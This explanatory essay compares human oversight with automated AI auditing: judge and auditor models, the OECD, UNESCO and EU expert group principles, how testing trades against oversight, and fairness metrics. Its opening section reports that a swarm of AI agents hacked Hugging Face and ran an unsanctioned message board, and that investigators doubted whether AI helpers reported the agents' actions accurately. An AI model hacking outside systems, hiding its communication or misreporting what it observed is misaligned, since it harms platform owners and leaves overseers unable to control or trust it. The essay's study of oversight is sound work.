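# Human oversight and automated auditing in responsible AI design

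## Two ways of checking an AI system, and the argument for combining them

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) check it in two ways. People read a system's output and correct, overrule or stop the system when something looks wrong. Software, increasingly another AI model, runs thousands of tests on the system and scores the results. Many researchers now argue for combining the two, with software doing a growing share of the checking while people continue to evaluate the results and decide what they mean.

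This division of labour already matters in practice. In the summer of 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the investigators faced about 1,300 records of agents at work, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' unsanctioned message board. METR's small team used AI models to help read this material. This cost roughly $400,000, and OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. At the end, the investigators still had doubts about whether their models had accurately reported what the agents did.

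### What an AI audit is

An AI audit systematically checks an AI system, called the target system, against stated claims, expectations or standards. Having a stated standard distinguishes an audit from informal testing. The standard can come from a law, the developer's own promises, or published principles such as those of the OECD, UNESCO and the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that an audit can include. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a company used in training, and evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. The auditor then has to report the findings. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a scan of the auditing field, lists the organisation under audit, the public, regulators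 and courts as possible recipients.

Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) describes a test of chatbots by the group of Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. The group compiled the abortion laws of the 50 US states, collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions real people might ask, and compared the answers with the law. On average, about 78% of the answers were accurate. Accuracy ranged from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont and tended to be lower in states with more restrictions.

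In automated auditing, software, often another AI model, writes the tests, runs them or scores the results. An auditor model devises tests and runs them on the target system, and a judge model scores or flags the system's outputs. A transcript is the full record of one test conversation or task. A human label is a person's verdict on a transcript or a single output, which auditors use to check or correct the automated scores. An audit can be partly automated, with software doing one of these jobs and people doing the rest. Any audit is limited by the system's auditability, meaning whether an auditor can examine its data, design and behaviour.

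Interpretation is deciding what an audit finding means, how much it matters and what should follow from it. The 44% for North Dakota is a finding. Metaxa's group interpreted the pattern as a "double burden" on people in restrictive states, and used national pregnancy data to estimate that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time. An accuracy score cannot settle the further question of whether a company should stop its chatbot from answering such questions. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) likewise write in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that audits provide information but do not determine how anyone should act on it.

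The word is easily confused with interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's inner workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of that field, proposes a workflow in which software identifies many internal features of a model, a language model describes each one, and human investigators study those whose descriptions are relevant to safety. Work like this might show why a chatbot gets North Dakota wrong. But a regulator can act on the 44% figure without knowing anything about the network, and would still have to decide how many wrong answers are too many even with a complete account of it.

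Either a developer or an outsider can audit an AI system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, thinks the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that runs it. When the product team checks its own product, he prefers to call it an evaluation or assurance. Brundage and colleagues point to the pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of a check or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Most outsiders are instead limited by access, since they see only public products and documents. Metaxa defines an AI audit as probing a system from outside without access to its internals, whereas Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for outsiders who get deep access to non-public information. Readers of an audit report therefore need to know which kind of audit it describes.

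Probing from outside has the longer history. Social scientists began running audit studies in the 1960s to see whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. According to Penn Engineering's interview with Metaxa, one of the earliest known AI audits concerned SABRE, the booking software that American Airlines developed in 1960. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". Computer scientists had worked since the 1970s on checking software against standards of function and reliability, according to Mökander and colleagues, who credit Sandvig and colleagues with proposing the "auditing of algorithms" as a governance tool in 2014. In 2023 New York City began to require companies that use AI tools in hiring to publish audit reports.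 Model-run testing is the most recent development. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used AI auditing agents to examine Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that lets AI agents test other models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had already built evaluations with an early version. In 2026 Anthropic linked Petri to Bloom, a second tool that tests one chosen behaviour in more depth, and transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

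### What human oversight is

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, monitor, correct, overrule or stop an AI system, and to decide whether to use it at all. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight must be deliberate, meaning that an organisation must assign people to the role and train them. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, they describe oversight at several levels. A radiologist corrects a faulty report on one patient, a system designer watches for a slow decline in accuracy and retrains the model, and a compliance officer orders retraining in response to patient reports.

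Overseeing a system in use is a different job from auditing it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human overseer as someone prepared and placed to monitor operations and intervene, without being necessary to every decision. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise notes that the term, in its narrower sense, refers to staff who watch a system while it runs. Auditors also work on live systems, sometimes continuously, so the two roles differ less in timing than in authority, since an overseer can halt the system but an auditor can only report on it.

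Automated auditing combines auditing and oversight, because the auditing software is itself an AI system that somebody has to oversee. A person who reads a judge model's verdicts and rejects some of them is both auditing the target system and overseeing the judge model.

### The argument in four premises

The case for automating more of the audit while people keep evaluation and interpretation rests on four premises:

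1. There is more AI behaviour to check than people can check by hand.
2. Machines can do part of the checking well enough.
3. Some parts of the checking need people, for two separate reasons: machines get those parts wrong, and someone must answer for the result.
4. People and machines can share the work without the machine's part weakening the human part.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of quantity most fully. A generative system accepts an effectively unlimited range of inputs, so a fixed pool of auditors falls behind. Most organisations that adopt such systems also lack the expertise, people and time for rigorous testing, and auditors who have to invent or read harmful material can be harmed by doing so. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than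 the methods for evaluating them. These problems alone do not justify automation, because an organisation could instead release fewer or narrower systems. The argument for automation therefore also requires a separate claim about what machines can do.

That claim depends on whether a model performs "well enough", which may vary from job to job. A model might be good at producing ten thousand test conversations but poor at telling which replies do harm. Anthropic makes a modest version of the claim, writing that its auditing agents "can reliably flag concerning behaviors in many settings". Flagging is less demanding than judging because a person can still review whatever the model flagged, although nobody reviews what it did not flag.

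Better models could weaken, and perhaps remove, the first reason for keeping people involved, which is that automated audits make errors. Whether an output is harmful depends on who asked and what that person will do with the answer, and Park and colleagues hold that models remain unreliable at judging this. Automated attackers also overlook harms specific to one domain, and they may share the blind spots of the models they test. The second reason, responsibility, would remain. If an audit clears a system that goes on to hurt someone, a person or an organisation has to answer for that, even if the judge model was more accurate than any human reviewer. Rowena Rodrigues combines the two reasons in *No Walkovers*, an article for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law on assessing how business activities affect human rights. She writes that AI tools "cannot and should not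 determine" whose concerns come first. Her "should not" would still apply if better tools made "cannot" untrue.

The argument includes the premise about sharing the work because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer who receives a finished draft with the failures already marked may sign it after a glance. The reviewer has then exercised no real judgement, and neither reason for wanting a person there applies. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. In an experiment with 71 auditors, Park and colleagues tested whether careful design can avoid this.

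Proponents of combining the two approaches divide the work between machines and people in different ways. Corrêa and Mönig (2024), in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, divide it by risk. In high-risk applications, they write, automation "must be accompanied by scalable human oversight and moderation". For red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, they say automated methods may suffice when the risk is minimal, but they call for human-led exercises as well when it is high. Park and colleagues divide the work by activity, marking each task in an audit as automated, augmented (a person does it with an agent's help) or reserved for human judgement. Their agents propose test prompts, flag candidate failures and draft reports, while the auditor decides what counts as a failure and the company's practitioners decide which findings require action.

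*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) instead divides the work between people and software by case. It draws on 350,000 conversations between an AI coaching tool and people between therapy sessions, far too many for clinicians to read attentively. Under its scheme, people investigate the conversations that the system flags, watch overall quality measures, and use their clinical judgement to improve the evaluation itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* divides the work by stage. People set the criteria, software applies them, and a rule fixed in advance determines when to call a person in.

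These schemes can coexist, but they can also require different levels of human involvement for the same system. A minimal-risk chatbot might go through Corrêa and Mönig's red teaming without a human tester, whereas in Park and colleagues' workflow a person still makes the final decision on every failure that enters a report.

### Two opposed views

Some critics think the argument leaves people too much to do. Emre Kazim says so most bluntly in a SiliconANGLE opinion piece, *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026). He has a commercial stake in its conclusion as co-founder of Holistic AI, an AI governance company. A human "in the loop" reviews a system's outputs one by one. Kazim considers this a fiction for a fraud model that evaluates millions of transactions an hour, or for an agent whose record of actions is too long for anyone to follow. He argues that by the time a person notices a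 machine-speed failure, the damage is done. He would have an independent AI system monitor the first under rules that people write, with every action logged and reversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) supports his diagnosis from a legal perspective, describing effective oversight as difficult when agents act at superhuman speed and interact with one another.

Kazim still wants people to set the standards, design the monitoring and take responsibility for failures, so he disagrees with the combined view less than his title suggests. The disagreement is mostly about whether people should judge individual results. His point about speed applies more to live oversight than to auditing, because no transaction is waiting while an auditor reads transcripts before a release, although the volume of transcripts remains a problem.

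*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, raises a dilemma for human review. When a general-purpose model takes over an analyst's reasoning, a reviewer who could already tell whether the analysis was right did not need the model, and one who could not must redo the work. The model therefore saves time only to the extent that people relax the checking. This dilemma assumes that checking an analysis takes about as much work as doing it. That seems plausible for a long analysis but less so for much of an audit, where a model can search thousands of transcripts and a person can confirm a flagged failure by reading one.

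Green made the opposite complaint in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that because people do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors, such policies create a "false sense of security" and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms while escaping blame for the harm. If he is right, responsibility is a poor reason for adding a human reviewer, since the reviewer's presence lets the agency avoid it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues also see a legal incentive in *Humanwashing* (2026), a title formed by analogy with greenwashing. On their reading, some rights under the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so even a nominal human role can prevent those rights from applying.

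Some who make this complaint still want people in the process. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. It asks organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether the institution protects them when they object. The same test would suit an audit. Someone who signs off a judge model's scores needs enough time to read a fair number of the transcripts, and enough authority to reject scores that the transcripts do not support.

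## What the OECD, UNESCO and EU expert group principles give to people and to testing

An auditor can use the principles of three bodies as a standard: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 member countries; UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture; and the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. All three want people to be able to oversee AI systems. They say less about how much testing can make up for a missing overseer, or about who should carry out an audit. None considers an audit in which one AI model judges another, so a reader has to infer their position on automated auditing from what they wrote about oversight and testing in general.

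### The OECD: a capacity for oversight, and no mention of audits

The OECD describes its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but adhering countries make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and May 2024, partly to account for generative AI.

In paragraph 1.2(b), the OECD asks "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people who play an active role in a system's life cycle, to put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight". This is weaker than it looks, because oversight is only one example of a safeguard, and a developer has to provide only the capacity for it, which nobody has to use. The safeguards should also be "consistent with the state of the art", so the duty changes as the technology does.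 If a judge model came to read transcripts more accurately than a tired reviewer, a developer could argue that state-of-the-art oversight now involves fewer people. The wording would also support a critic who replied that better tools let people oversee more, and that they therefore should.

Under paragraph 1.4(b), mechanisms should exist so that a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". The paragraph does not specify who does the overriding. A background note published with the Recommendation describes the 2024 change as allowing for override, repair and decommissioning "by human interaction", but the note is explanatory material, which according to the OECD does not necessarily reflect the official views of its member countries. On the adopted wording alone, a monitoring program that shuts down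 a failing agent would satisfy 1.4(b), which is close to the arrangement that Kazim wants for systems too fast for people to follow. However, a shut-off that no person could trigger or reverse would fit badly with 1.2(b), and the OECD wants readers to consider the principles as a whole.

Under principle 1.5, AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their role. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable, "to enable analysis of the AI system's outputs and responses to inquiry". These records would be very useful to an auditor, but the OECD does not specify who should do the analysing or inquiring, and the Recommendation never uses the word "audit". The five principles do not mention testing either, but they cover it indirectly. Under 1.5(c), AI actors should manage risks in every phase of a system's life cycle, which the OECD defines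 to include testing and evaluation.

The OECD filled many of these gaps later in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence is the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm its business causes or is linked to. The guidance consists mostly of practical examples, arranged in six steps. Companies that develop or operate AI should review how people will use and oversee a system's output, and might let some of the people affected take part in its tests. They should also try to test the tools and metrics they use to measure risk, and to establish that these have "proven, quantifiable utility".

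That last item applies to automated auditing. A judge model is a tool for measuring risk, so a company that relies on one should know how often its verdicts are wrong. Somebody has to supply trustworthy verdicts to compare with the model's, although the OECD does not require a person to determine the error rate.

The word "audit" appears several times in the guidance but not in the Recommendation. The OECD calls traceability "essential to enable the auditing of a system" and suggests that companies keep records of their data sources, complete code and whatever others would need to reproduce the outputs. It also suggests periodic "internal or third-party reviews or audits", but these check whether the company has met its own due diligence commitments and need not involve testing a model. Under remediation, the OECD lists audits of algorithms by independent panels as one way to help people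 already harmed. A company could follow most of the guidance without letting an outsider test its system before release.

The OECD mostly asks companies to decide how to divide work between people and machines, and to write the decision down. A plan for responding to failures could state how far decisions "are automated versus left to human operators". Companies should also seek to be transparent about human review of significant decisions. The guidance recommends AI for some checking, such as searching supplier data for signs of harm that would be difficult or costly to monitor by hand. Proponents of automated audits similarly argue that there is too much material for people to check.

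The OECD considers that human checking can harm the people who do it. Its guidance gives the scenario of a company that buys labelled images to train a system for detecting skin cancer. The supplier's workers must view thousands of images, some graphic, and many report damage to their mental health. The OECD treats the buyer as directly linked to that harm, and says the buyer may also be contributing to it if it keeps buying and does nothing. An audit firm that pays people to label disturbing transcripts would be in a similar position.

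### UNESCO: people may hand over control but not responsibility

All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) in November 2021. Its application is voluntary. It is much longer than the OECD's text and deals with delegation more openly.

In paragraph 36, UNESCO accepts that people will sometimes rely on AI systems because they work well. It adds that "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans", and that an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". People can therefore cede control to a system while remaining responsible for what it does. A hospital may let software decide which scans a radiologist sees first, but the hospital is still responsible if the software ranks a scan showing a tumour last. In the same way, an auditor may let a judge model score 50,000 transcripts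 but remains responsible for the scores, however accurate the model is.

However, responsibility does not have to rest with an individual. Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that it can always be attributed "to physical persons or to existing legal entities", and a company is a legal entity. Paragraph 42 distributes it among AI actors according to their roles, and paragraph 68 rules out giving AI systems legal personality. An audit firm could therefore meet UNESCO's standard of responsibility by accepting responsibility for an automated result, even if no named employee had read anything.

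UNESCO asks for more when a decision may involve life and death, or has effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. In those cases, "final human determination should apply" (paragraph 26). Paragraph 36 repeats the point about life and death but qualifies it with "as a rule". Whether this covers audits is debatable. A company can withdraw a product that an audit wrongly cleared, so the clearance looks reversible, but a patient injured by the product in the meantime may not recover. On the more natural reading, a person has to decide whether to release a system that could cause such harm, however much software contributed to the evidence.

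In paragraph 35, UNESCO also extends oversight beyond individual oversight to include "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". It does not define public oversight, but other paragraphs suggest what it might involve. Paragraph 39 values transparency because it allows public scrutiny, and paragraph 62 gives data protection authorities and other public bodies a part in monitoring the systems that governments buy. Even a careful reviewer inside a company does not provide this public oversight. The University of Pennsylvania group that compared chatbots' answers with state abortion laws contributed to it by publishing its results, although nobody in the group could have corrected or stopped a chatbot. Under paragraph 38, people directly affected by a decision should be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision".

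UNESCO's Recommendation explicitly calls for audits, unlike the OECD's. In paragraph 43, UNESCO asks for "oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence mechanisms", protection for whistle-blowers, and designs that make systems auditable and traceable. In paragraph 56, it proposes certification with different levels of audit, regular monitoring and, where necessary, re-certification. Paragraph 58 suggests that organisations consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee the auditing. These paragraphs don't mention software as an auditor, but paragraph 64 calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", and software is well suited to checking whether a system reaches such levels.

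The Recommendation's main practical tool is the ethical impact assessment, and in paragraph 49 UNESCO committed to developing a methodology for it. Governments set out the procedure. An assessment identifies a system's benefits and risks, including its effects on human rights, labour and the environment, with special attention to marginalised people. If a system might threaten human rights, its developers test it broadly before putting it on the market, in real-world conditions if needed. Monitoring continues for the rest of the system's life. The assessment should include external review, be open to the public where appropriate, and let citizens take part.

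Testing is one part of this process. An automated audit could do much of the testing and help with the monitoring, but running more tests would not give citizens a say. Under paragraph 57, public authorities should also consider whether adopting AI is appropriate at all before they choose a method, and an accuracy score cannot settle that question.

### The EU expert group: three forms of human oversight

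The expert group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments on a first draft. To count as trustworthy, a system has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and it has to meet seven requirements. The list begins with human agency and oversight and ends with accountability. The group describes three forms that oversight can take:

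- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its social, economic, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

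A bank that screens payments for fraud could use all three kinds of human oversight. An employee in the loop confirms each decision to block a payment before it takes effect. Analysts on the loop help set the thresholds and watch for a rise in false alarms. Managers in command decide whether the software may block payments or only flag them.

The forms apply to an audit in much the same way. With a person in the loop, somebody confirms each of the judge model's verdicts. On the loop, people help write the scoring instructions and monitor whether the judge's verdicts stay close to their own. In command, they decide what the audit is for, whether a judge model is suitable for the topic, and what to do about the findings. Much of the debate about automated auditing concerns whether auditors can stay on the loop without being in it. The expert group wrote that the ability to intervene in every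 decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It is often impossible because there are too many decisions, and it can be undesirable when a reviewer would delay an urgent decision or replace a correct output with a wrong one.

All three forms specify where a person can step in, but they do not guarantee that the person will understand what is going on. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a related criticism of "levels of autonomy", the scales that rank systems by how much they do without a person. It uses the strategist John Boyd's model of action, a loop in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. According to the paper, the scales concentrate on deciding and acting, whereas their known failures mostly concern orientation, which means making sense of the situation. The same criticism seems to apply to the expert group's three forms. For example, an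 auditor who can reject any of a judge's scores is not much use if they cannot tell which ones are wrong.

The guidelines mainly call for systems that can be audited. According to the European Commission's summary, auditability plays a key role, "especially in critical applications". The expert group accepts both internal and external auditors. Where a system affects fundamental rights, the group wants an independent audit to be possible but does not require one.

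On testing, the group warned that traditional methods are not enough for AI, because a system's behaviour depends on context and can vary between runs. It said that tests should begin early and continue after deployment, and that as diverse a group of people as possible should design and perform them. Automated auditing has trouble meeting this last demand. An auditor model can write ten thousand test conversations overnight, but they all come from one source, and adding a second model may not help much if the two learned from similar data. One way to respect the group's intention would be to have people from different backgrounds propose the situations to test and have models produce variations on them.

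The guidelines came with a trial list of questions for organisations to ask about their own systems. After a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, the expert group presented a revised version as the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI is a self-assessment checklist, available as a document and as a web tool. Organisations can leave out questions or add their own to suit their sector. In Diakopoulos's terms, a product team that fills it in has carried out an evaluation rather than an audit. An auditor could still use the answers, because each one is a claim that somebody else can check.

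### The three sets of principles compared

The table includes the OECD's later guidance where it adds something to the Recommendation.

| | OECD | UNESCO | European Commission's expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays with people | A capacity for human agency and oversight; accountability according to role | The choice to hand over control; final decisions that are irreversible or a matter of life and death; ultimate responsibility | The choice whether and how to use a system; some form of oversight |
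| What people may delegate | No general limit; the guidance has companies decide how far to automate | Control, "in limited contexts" | Individual decisions, with more testing and stricter governance in return |
| Who audits | Nobody in the Recommendation; internal staff, third parties or independent panels in the guidance | External reviewers and certification schemes, perhaps under an independent ethics officer | Internal or external auditors; independent ones should be able to where fundamental rights are at stake |
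| What remains unsaid | Who overrides a failing system | Which contexts count as limited; how public oversight works | How much testing makes up for how much oversight; who has to read the tests |

Only UNESCO names a class of decisions in which a person should have the last word, so the OECD and the expert group are more permissive about high-stakes decisions, at least as written. The expert group is the only one of the three with a rule that connects oversight to testing, and that rule comes closest to settling how much of an audit people can leave to machines.

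### Whether testing can replace oversight

The expert group says that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance is required". For example, if a company cannot have anyone read a chatbot's replies before users see them, it has to test the chatbot more thoroughly and govern it more strictly than a company whose staff approve every reply.

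This rule does not permit developers to replace people with tests, though a developer could quote it that way. Under the rule, a lack of oversight creates a duty to test, but the group did not say that enough testing entitles a company to remove its overseers. The rule also concerns the oversight that people "can" exercise, so it fits cases where oversight is impossible better than cases where it is expensive. Human oversight is also one of the seven requirements in its own right, so a company cannot eliminate it by testing more. At a minimum, somebody in command has to decide whether to use the system.

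The rule is also hard to apply because it does not specify how much additional testing makes up for a given reduction in oversight. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 times, and that a reviewer who reads every reply before it goes out catches 60% of the harmful ones. Users then see 0.4 harmful replies per 1,000. If the company removes the reviewer, it has to reduce the chatbot's own failure rate to 0.4 per 1,000 to leave users no worse off, and it needs evidence that it has done so. When *n* independent tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. To show a rate of 0.0004 or lower, the company would therefore need about 7,500 realistic test conversations in a row without a harmful reply.

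Even then, the tests and the reviewer would not be interchangeable. The reviewer sees what users actually ask, including questions no tester thought of, while tests can expose a failure before anybody gets hurt. Two arrangements with the same overall failure rate could therefore let through quite different harms.

Somebody also has to decide whether each of those 7,500 replies is harmful, which takes 250 hours at two minutes per reply. If people do this, the rule has moved the human work from live conversations to test conversations. That can still save a lot of work, since a popular chatbot may hold millions of conversations between versions. But the reading has to be repeated for each new version, and each additional language or topic adds to it.

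The company could instead have a judge model read the transcripts. The judge is also an AI system, so the expert group's rule applies to it, and the less human oversight it has, the more testing it needs. Testing the judge requires correct verdicts for comparison. A second judge model could provide them, but the company would then need evidence that the second judge is accurate, so people eventually have to label some of the transcripts themselves. The OECD's advice that companies test their measuring tools supports the same conclusion. On this interpretation, software may do most of the reading, provided that people read enough to establish how far they can trust it. Their sample would have to include replies that the judge did not flag.

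A more serious weakness is that the rule assumes a company knows how much oversight it has, yet a company can easily overstate this. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, shares Green's concern about reviewers who add little but deflect blame (EDPS, 2025). Under the expert group's rule, a company that counts such a reviewer as strong oversight can also conclude that it needs less testing, which leaves it without effective oversight or adequate testing.

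A company could also measure the oversight by adding replies it knows to be harmful to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The result in the example above depended on the reviewer catching 60%. If the reviewer actually catches only 10%, users see 0.9 harmful replies per 1,000, and the company should have been testing far more.

UNESCO's principles limit how far testing can replace human oversight. When a decision is irreversible or a matter of life and death, a person should make the final decision, however well the system has performed in tests. The EU expert group's rule has no such limit, although the group allows the degree of oversight to depend on a system's area of application and its risks.

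### Are the principles too vague?

Many critics fault the principles for lacking detail, and much of this argument has consisted of supplying it. The chatbots that answered questions about abortion law illustrate the problem. Under the OECD's principles, the developers are accountable and should keep records. UNESCO's would add an impact assessment and some external review. The expert group would expect extensive testing, because nobody can check every answer in advance. But a developer whose chatbot did badly on North Dakota's law would not learn from any of them what accuracy is good enough, or whether a person should have read the answers. The OECD's and UNESCO's texts repeatedly use qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "appropriate to the context", which leave such decisions to the organisation with an interest in the result.

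Some critics of the EU guidelines attribute their vagueness to politics. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, a critique carried by the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, industry representatives in the expert group removed the principles that were meant to be non-negotiable. Others object that the guidelines are voluntary. *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), whose subtitle calls them a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement, warns of "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose whichever set of principles suits them. It points to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a well-established alternative. The digital rights organisation Access Now had a member in the expert group and supported its aims, but its *Laying down the law on AI* also insists that the guidelines can only be a first step.

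Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group, did not really dispute that. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* presents the guidelines as part of "a continuous journey" towards a suitable system of governance. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, also treats them as a tool of governance, noting that they disclaim any role as legal advice yet place accountability and transparency at the heart of trustworthy AI. On this view, principles establish what matters, and more detailed instruments follow. Some have followed, including the OECD's due diligence guidance and the EU's AI Act, which made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. ALTAI is a smaller example. According to the European Commission's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website for the tool, feedback from the pilot led the drafters to limit adjectives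 that were open to interpretation and to separate legal obligations clearly from recommendations. The people who tried to use the principles had evidently found some of them too vague.

Another defence of the general wording is that wide agreement requires it. 193 countries are unlikely to agree on one error rate for chatbots, and a figure that suited a chatbot would be useless for a system that reads scans. The principles still rule some things out. A company would directly contradict UNESCO's principles if it blamed its AI system for a harm, as if the system could carry the responsibility, or if it let software make an irreversible decision without a person having the final say. A system that no person or mechanism could override would fail the OECD's standard.

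This defence works well for thresholds, which have to vary between uses, but less well for who reads the tests. The expert group could have added to its rule a requirement that people check a sample of any automated test results and measure how well their reviewers perform. That requirement would make as much sense for a hospital as for a bank, and the rule would not have to specify any numbers.

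## Turning a principle into something that can be tested

Before an auditor can test a system against a principle such as fairness, someone has to make the principle specific. Suppose a company uses software to screen job applications, and the software either passes applicants on to a recruiter or rejects them. The auditor first turns fairness into a requirement for this tool, for example that qualified applicants should have the same chance of passing whichever group they belong to. The auditor then chooses a measure, such as the share of qualified applicants in each group whom the tool passes, and a threshold, perhaps that the shares may differ by at most five percentage points. Finally, the auditor runs the tool on a set of applications and compares the difference in shares with the threshold.

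Running the test is the only step that is purely computational, though software can inform the earlier ones. For example, if the tool passes about 80% of qualified applicants, software can calculate that the auditor needs roughly 500 of them in each group to measure the gap to within five points at 95% confidence. But people have to decide whether five points is the right limit, whether the requirement should concern qualified applicants or everyone who applies, and who counts as qualified. If the company uses past managers' ratings to define "qualified", and those managers underrated women, a tool that copies their judgements can pass the test.

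The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, which is often sensitive information. Amendments to the EU's AI Act made this somewhat easier in July 2026 by extending the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Corrêa and Mönig derive minimum requirements for certifying AI systems from six principles. They warn that ethical questions rarely have easy yes-or-no answers, and they think requirements should vary with the application, the level of risk and the people affected.

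### Two measures of fairness that disagree

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply. In both groups, the tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. The groups differ only in how many applicants are qualified, with 50 in group A and 20 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
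| Unqualified applicants who pass | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| All applicants who pass | 45 | 24 |
| Share of passes that are right | 89% | 67% |

The tool meets the requirement above, because a qualified applicant has the same chance of passing in either group. But the recruiter sees only the people who passed, and one pass in nine is wrong for group A, compared with one in three for group B. The tool is unfair by that measure, and a recruiter who notices the difference may start to distrust passes from group B, which would harm the 16 people who deserved theirs. The tool also fails a third common measure, demographic parity, which compares the share of all applicants who pass in each group (45% for A and 24% for B).

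The gap between 89% and 67% comes from the mix of applicants. The odds that a pass is right equal the odds that an applicant is qualified, multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates for qualified and unqualified applicants, which is 80/10 = 8. In group A, the odds of being qualified are 1 to 1, so the odds that a pass is right are 8 to 1. In group B, the odds of being qualified are 1 to 4, so the odds that a pass is right are 2 to 1. If these two pass rates are the same in both groups but the shares of qualified applicants differ, passes will be more reliable in the group with the larger share, unless the tool never passes an unqualified applicant.

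The company could make passes equally reliable, but only by giving up equal error rates. If the tool wrongly passed just 2 of group B's 80 unqualified applicants and still passed 16 qualified ones, 16 of the group's 18 passes (89%) would be correct. An unqualified applicant would then be four times as likely to pass in group A as in group B.

### The impossibility result

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind. It concerns tools that give each person a probability instead of a pass or a rejection. For the screening tool, their three conditions of fairness would be:

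- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in a group who receive a score of 70%, about 70% are in fact qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** qualified people receive the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** unqualified people receive the same average score in both groups.

A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of qualified people. To see why, let *x* be the average score of unqualified applicants and *y* the average score of qualified applicants. The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. For group A this gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50, or *x* + *y* = 1. For group B it gives 80*x* + 20*y* = 20, or 4*x*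 + *y* = 1. Both equations hold only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the tool must give every unqualified person a score of 0 and every qualified person a 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many other solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a tool can even come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also holds when a panel of people sets the scores, so replacing the software with human recruiters would not avoid it.

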